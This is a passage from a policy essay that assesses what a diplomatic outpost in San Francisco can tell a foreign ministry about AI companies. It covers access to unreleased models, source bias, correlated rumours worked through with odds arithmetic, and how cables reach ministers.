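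Small states are almost absent from the reporting. Denmark could rely on the EU to negotiate for it. A small country outside the EU, with few Anthropic customers and no testing institute, probably had to wait until the company restored service for everyone. It could still have used other companies' models or open-weight models, which no American order can switch off. Anthropic did not know how long the wait would be, though a diplomat in San Francisco might have learned something about it for a country like Kenya or Uruguay.

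These cases are a fair test of whether an outpost can secure access, because governments with and without one lost the models at the same moment. We can learn little from them about whether an outpost can supply information, because diplomatic cables are secret. If a consul told London in August that Mythos 5.1 was likely to go to American organisations first, the public record would look the same. The cases also cover only half a year under one American administration, and nearly all of them concern Anthropic, whose relations with Washington were unusually bad for part of that time. Google or OpenAI might have received a telephone call in June instead of the order Anthropic received, and a diplomat with friends at either company might then have had more warning.

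## What an outpost can and cannot tell a ministry

Diplomatic cables usually stay secret for years, so outsiders cannot count how often a post in San Francisco was right. They can still work out where a post is likely to help by looking at who holds the answers to the questions a ministry might ask. The ministry also needs somebody at home who can judge what the post sends and get it to a minister in time.

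### Seven questions

A ministry can learn most of what it wants to know about who is hiring and raising money from published sources. Companies advertise their vacancies, and those with traded shares have to file accounts. An analyst in Madrid could count a laboratory's vacancies every month. Published sources don't cover plans that companies have not yet announced, such as a start-up's next funding round or a laboratory's search for a building abroad. A trade officer often hears about these from people who want help, as China's consulate in Houston did from Carmell Therapeutics. Such plans are less reliable than accounts, since a founder who hopes to raise $20 million may raise only $5 million.

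Living nearby probably helps an official most in learning what people in the field expect. Many of them publish their views, but they may speak more freely at dinner than in writing. An official who sees the same engineers every month will notice if their forecasts shorten from five years to two. The official can report their opinions quite accurately, but those opinions may still be wrong.

A company may change the date it plans to release a model. More people learn the date in the last few weeks before release, including outside testers and early customers, but most have promised to keep it secret. A policy manager might tell a diplomat the likely month, especially if a European launch will be late and the company wants ministers to know why. The date matters little to most ministries, but a ministry that protects hospitals from hacking could use an extra fortnight to prepare.

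The evidence is better on whether an outpost can tell a ministry what an unreleased model can do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of companies a preview of its Claude Mythos model. European authorities knew almost nothing about the model while Britain was already running its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. At the end of May, European Commission officials were due to fly to San Francisco to learn more about its abilities and ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). By then, the EU had kept an office in the city for more than three and a half years.

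The comparison is a little unfair to the EU office. Its staff may have arranged the trip, and a visit from senior officials puts more pressure on a company than a request from a small local team. Quartz (2026) also reported that Anthropic wanted clearance from Washington before giving foreign governments access, and that Washington had blocked some of the company's earlier attempts to include more users. But the Commission lacked both testers with access to the model and permission from the American government, and a diplomat in San Francisco could not supply either.

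Living in San Francisco doesn't help an official much in learning how much computing power an AI company uses either. A friendly researcher may know what one team uses but probably not the company's total. The best outside figures are rough estimates such as Epoch AI's. Most of the largest data centres are also far from the Bay Area, so an official who wants to see one still has to fly there.

Anthropic published its own figures in September, so analysts at home can also follow how far AI is automating AI research. A local official can check those figures against what engineers say about their work. If a company reports that AI leads a quarter of its research and its engineers describe something very different, the official should tell the ministry. However, the official cannot get a percentage from such conversations, and engineers at other companies may be at a different stage.

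An outpost will find it hardest to learn how a company would act in a crisis, because the company's leaders may not have decided. Past conduct is probably the best guide. In spring 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and staff of the EU agency ENISA to discuss its Mythos model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined because the invitation came at short notice. The companies did act differently, but the evidence is thin because it consists of one offer and one refusal involving different models.

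A company's promises are a weaker guide. Anthropic later invited ENISA to use Mythos. The American order followed, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA therefore seems to have lost an offer of access in June, not access it was already using.

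Local contacts become more useful once a crisis has started. In September 2021 Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, then Denmark's tech ambassador, told British MPs that access to company headquarters let her office act more quickly (Foreign Affairs Committee, *Tech and the future of UK foreign policy*, 2021). She said Denmark had needed companies to take down compromising videos of Afghans who had helped Danish forces, and to make a coronavirus passport app available to Danes. This is her account of her own office, but it is plausible because a company can grant such requests by itself.

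The table gives a judgement on each question, marked "evidence" if a documented case or figure supports it and "reasoning" if it follows from who holds the information and what they have to gain by sharing it.

| Question | Layer that holds the answer | Best channel | Reliability | What a local post adds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hiring and raising money? | Published, with early plans circulating | Analysts at home, plus a trade office for unannounced plans | High for accounts, moderate for plans | Earlier notice of some plans | Evidence for the channels, reasoning for how much notice |
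| What do people in the field expect? | Circulating and published | Resident official | High as a record of opinion, uncertain as a forecast | A lot | Reasoning |
| When will a model come out? | Company-held until the last weeks | The company's policy staff | Moderate, because plans change | A little notice, mainly of regional delays | Reasoning |
| What can an unreleased model do? | Company-held, sometimes state-restricted | Testing institute with access | High for the tasks it tests | Very little | Evidence |
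| How much computing power does a company use? | Company-held | Independent estimates and company disclosures | A rough range | Very little | Evidence for the estimates, reasoning for the post |
| How far is AI automating AI research? | Company-held, partly published | Company disclosures and evaluators with inside access | Moderate, because companies choose what to publish | A check against what engineers say | Evidence for the channel, reasoning for the check |
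| How would a company act in a crisis? | Company-held, if its leaders have decided, and partly up to the US government | Past conduct beforehand, direct contact and the Washington embassy during it | Low beforehand, better during it | Faster contact | Evidence from a few cases |

### How local reports go wrong

Companies tell officials what they want governments to believe. Ittelson and Rauchbauer found in their interviews that some see a government mainly as a customer and are reluctant to discuss wider policy. A company that hopes to sell a model to a health ministry has reason to exaggerate what the model can do, and may play down the same abilities when a safety regulator asks. An official can partly correct for this by giving more weight to statements that go against the company's interests, such as a sales manager's admission that a product fails in Portuguese, because such admissions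 are probably true.

The people an official meets also tend to know each other. They go to the same parties, read the same newsletters and move between the same few employers, so a view can seem more widely held than it is. In December 2025, Goldman (2025) described frustration in Silicon Valley with outsiders who thought AI progress had stalled or dismissed the technology as a source of "useless slop". The insiders were right about progress, which sped up in 2026. But people can be right about a technology and still misjudge how voters in Denmark will react to it, and an official who socialises mainly with them may come to make the same mistake.

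The circle is more varied than outsiders often suppose. Qureshi summarises a June 2026 interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers San Francisco's AI subcultures. Sun found that some people were sincerely optimistic, some feared a permanent underclass and others wanted to build a worthy successor to humanity. An official who knows only one of these groups could easily report its opinions home as those of the whole industry. The interview is free online, so an analyst in Copenhagen could use it to check whether the official's contacts are typical.

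Confidentiality makes an outpost's sample of sources worse. Employees who know the most about an unreleased model have usually promised not to discuss it, so an official hears more from people who know less or who left some time ago. Silence is also hard to interpret, because an engineer who refuses to talk about a training run may be hiding a breakthrough or a failure, or may refuse all such questions on principle.

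Officials may also want to work for the companies they report on. The best-known case is Casper Klynge, Denmark's first tech ambassador. Microsoft (2020) announced on 17 January 2020 that he would become its vice president for European government affairs on 1 March, reporting to its president, Brad Smith. As ambassador, Klynge had singled out Smith as accessible when other companies were hard to reach.

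There is no public evidence that Klynge favoured Microsoft while he was ambassador. Microsoft did take governments more seriously than most of its competitors, so his praise may have been accurate, but nobody reading his cables afterwards could be sure of that. Microsoft also gained someone who knew how a European foreign ministry assesses technology companies. Klynge later moved to the Danish Chamber of Commerce, according to the OECD.

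AI companies have also been hiring local political staff in San Francisco. Pho (2026) reports in *Ex-Manny Yekutiel spokesman now works at Anthropic* that a failed candidate for the city's governing board and a former assistant district attorney are among those now at Anthropic or OpenAI. A consulate's staff might well have known people like them, and they need to be more careful with a city hall contact who has become a company spokesman.

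A government would be unwise to ban such moves. It wants people who understand the industry, and few of them would accept a job that barred them from working in it afterwards. It can require officials to disclose job talks with a company as soon as they begin, stop them reporting on that company, and make them wait some months before they lobby their old colleagues. Sending two people to important meetings also helps, because it gives the ministry a second account of what the company said.

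### One rumour, three reports

The small circle causes an error that a ministry can calculate with simple arithmetic. Suppose that, before hearing from anyone, the ministry sees a 20% chance that an AI company will launch its next model in Europe six months late. Suppose also that a contact is three times as likely to report the delay if it is real as if it is not.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance gives odds of 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or 0.25. Each independent report multiplies the odds by three. The probability is then the odds divided by one plus the odds.

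| Independent reports | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20% |
| 1 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.75 ÷ 1.75 = 43% |
| 2 | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 2.25 ÷ 3.25 = 69% |
| 3 | 2.25 × 3 = 6.75 | 6.75 ÷ 7.75 = 87% |

Three independent reports therefore justify a probability of about 87%. But if all three contacts are repeating what the same product manager told them, the ministry has only one piece of evidence, which justifies a probability of about 43%. Treating the reports as independent would then make the ministry about 87% confident in a claim that is more likely to be false than true.

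Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims like this one are true. A contact who reports 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones is three times as likely to report a claim if it is true. That contact would report 120 true claims and 160 false ones, so 43% of the reported claims would be true. Three independent contacts would all report about 43 of the true claims and only six of the false ones, so 87% of the claims reported by all three would be true, as before.

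An official should also report the contacts who had heard nothing. Using the same numbers, a contact says nothing 40% of the time when a claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, so each silence halves the odds that the claim is true. If one contact reports the delay and two others, asked separately, know nothing about it, the odds are 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.19. This is a probability of 16%, lower than before the official asked anyone. If the cable mentioned only the contact who had heard about the delay, the ministry would put the probability at 43%. Silence is weaker evidence if the two contacts were not free to talk, because they would have said nothing either way.

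In practice, contacts are usually only partly independent of one another. One may have heard the rumour from a friend and then noticed that the company had stopped hiring for its European launch team. The official can ask each contact how they know, and should put the answers in the cable. If all three mention the same person, a fourth conversation in the same circle will probably add little. It would be better to look for a different kind of evidence, such as a job advertisement or what the company has told European customers.

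Governments can also make this mistake with each other's reports. Diplomats in San Francisco meet regularly to compare notes, so three of them may send the same rumour to three governments. When those governments share their reports, each will think that two allies have confirmed its own.

### Who reads the report

An official can collect a good report without being able to judge it. Tobias Feakin, then Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs and critical technology, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that diplomats could ask sensible questions and collect "good cabling material" without knowing how AI algorithms work. Australia ran regional training courses for its diplomats and gave them a strategy with specific objectives, so they knew roughly what to look for. This is a sensible way to use a large diplomatic service, but somebody at home must be able to tell whether an engineer's remark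 about a training method is important, out of date or wrong.

In March 2022 Chris Jones, a Foreign Office director, said that expertise in technology and science was limited across the British government and that his department often struggled to reach enough of the right people. He was speaking at a later session of the Foreign Affairs Committee's inquiry, *Tech and the future of UK foreign policy* (2022). Charlotte Watts, the department's chief scientific adviser, was more positive, pointing to research analysts who combined knowledge of new technology and geopolitics, and to a science network of 200 staff in 40 posts.

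They may both have been right, because a department can employ many scientists and still have nobody free who understands AI when a cable about it arrives.

In July 2022 the Foreign Affairs Committee called the British government's response to authoritarian states' use of technology "incoherent and muted", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government does not yet understand threat of technology to foreign policy*. In October the government promised a Technology Centre of Expertise in the Foreign Office and a larger network of tech envoys, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee (2022). Britain has since built up its AI Security Institute. If someone sends the institute's testers a cable about a new model, they could judge it better than almost any foreign ministry could.

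### Getting it to a minister

Governments do not seem to publish figures on how long a cable takes to reach a minister, but the time difference alone can delay it by a day. Suppose a consul in San Francisco sends a report to London at 5 p.m. on a Friday. It arrives at 1 a.m. on Saturday, and an adviser reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the adviser has a question, the consul will not be back at work until 5 p.m. London time, so the minister gets a checked version on Monday evening at the earliest.

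An official with urgent news would presumably telephone, which is much quicker, so the ordinary route matters for news that does not look urgent yet. Each person who shortens a report on the way up may also drop the explanation of how the consul knows. "One former employee thinks the launch may slip" can easily become "the launch will slip" by the time it reaches the minister, who then cannot apply the arithmetic above. Advisers can prevent this by keeping a probability and a short description of the source in even the briefest version.

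Reports also have to pass between departments. Jones told MPs that the Foreign Office "very rarely" owned the technology policies it presented abroad. A diplomat's cable therefore goes first to a department that usually cannot act on it, and the health, energy or interior ministry that could may not know it exists. Departments also compete, so a trade ministry trying to attract an AI company's next office may not want the interior ministry to read about the company's security problems before the deal is signed.

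Denmark and Australia both reported some progress with this. Engtoft Meldgaard told MPs that her office had sped up cooperation with other Danish ministries and had contributed to legislation and to a government white paper on technology and democracy. Feakin chaired a regular meeting of Australian departments to set priorities. He remembered it growing from a handful of departments to a large group, but admitted that this was an unscientific measure. High attendance shows that departments are interested, but some may have come mainly to protect their own budgets.

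The problem extends beyond Europe and Australia. In a discussion of science diplomacy published by JST, Japan's science and technology agency, participants thought that coordination between ministries had become "more important than ever". They wanted a framework for it and suggested that committees set up under international science agreements include all the relevant ministries.

Britain still had not solved this problem by 2026. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Science diplomacy* inquiry, which began in April 2025, examined how Britain could use research to support growth, influence and national security. Presenting its report to the Commons in July 2026, the committee's chair put Britain in the "premier league" for science and for its diplomatic network, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*. The chair added that "we do not know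 where we stand when it comes to science diplomacy". The inquiry covered science in general, so its findings are of little use for judging any one post. But a government without an agreed purpose for its science diplomacy will struggle to tell an attaché in California what to find out.

Secrecy causes a different kind of delay. A foreign ministry may classify a cable to protect the person who talked, and the engineer who runs a hospital's computer network will probably not have clearance to read it. The usual solution is to write two versions, one that includes the source for a few readers and one with only the practical advice. The hospital can then learn which software to update without learning who warned the consul about a new hacking method. Promises to keep a company's test results confidential are harder to work around, because a tester who passes on even a summary may lose access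 to the next model.

### Science advisers in foreign ministries

Some foreign ministries employ a science adviser, who can explain a technical report to diplomats and knows which scientists elsewhere in government to ask. During the coronavirus pandemic one such adviser, Watts, briefed the Foreign Office's leaders and heads of mission every week. An adviser who did the same for AI could compare an outpost's report with test results and company disclosures before the report reached a minister.

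These advisers have their own international network, FMSTAN, which met with a similar EU network in Copenhagen on 17 December 2025. Participants from more than 30 countries attended in person or online. Engtoft Meldgaard, who heads a tech diplomacy office, spoke about technology's effects on geopolitics and the growing influence of companies, according to INGSA's *Join FMSTAN and EU Network*. Advisers like those in the audience should be reading such offices' reports.

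Science advisers had another occasion to meet in Paris in November 2026. UNESCO's symposium on 9 November, *Reinventing science diplomacy in a changing world*, had support from the European Commission and was open to anyone interested. The fourth Chief Science Advisors Roundtable was due the next day, alongside the Paris Peace Forum. An open symposium is a good place to compare how ministries organise their advice, but nobody can discuss a confidential cable there. The contacts may be worth more than the speeches, because an adviser in a small ministry with no AI specialist could later telephone a colleague in a larger one and ask whether a claim from California makes sense.

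### Whether a report has ever changed a decision

No public case shows that an outpost's report changed a government's decision about AI. The closest examples each lack something:

- The British science network supplied the information for the Foreign Office's international analysis during the pandemic. Jones, who had run the network, said the department could not have provided that intelligence without it. This is good evidence that a ministry can use its posts' reports when it urgently needs them, but the subject was a disease and Jones did not name a decision that the reports changed.
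- Engtoft Meldgaard told MPs about her office's contribution to Danish laws and the white paper, but did not point to a decision on AI or a report that led to one.
- The AI Security Institute's letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 did affect what a prime minister proposed on AI. But it came from testers based in London.

There is no clear public case of a missed warning either. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is not a clear case because it surprised the AI industry itself, as *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026) reported. The general danger was already known, and governments lacked only the date and the name of the company. Some people had already been calling Washington's power to cut off foreign users a "kill switch" (Fortune, 2026).

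As with the contacts who had heard nothing, the lack of public successes is weak evidence against the outposts. Most successes would stay hidden because cables are confidential, but governments like to publicise what their diplomats achieve. Denmark lists its results online and Britain's science network publishes success stories, so a striking case on AI would probably have appeared by now, at least in vague terms.

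A ministry could record the date of each report from its post, the date the same fact became public, whether the report proved correct, and what anyone did with it. After a year, it would know how much notice the post had given and on which of the seven questions. A parliamentary committee could ask for the totals without seeing the cables.
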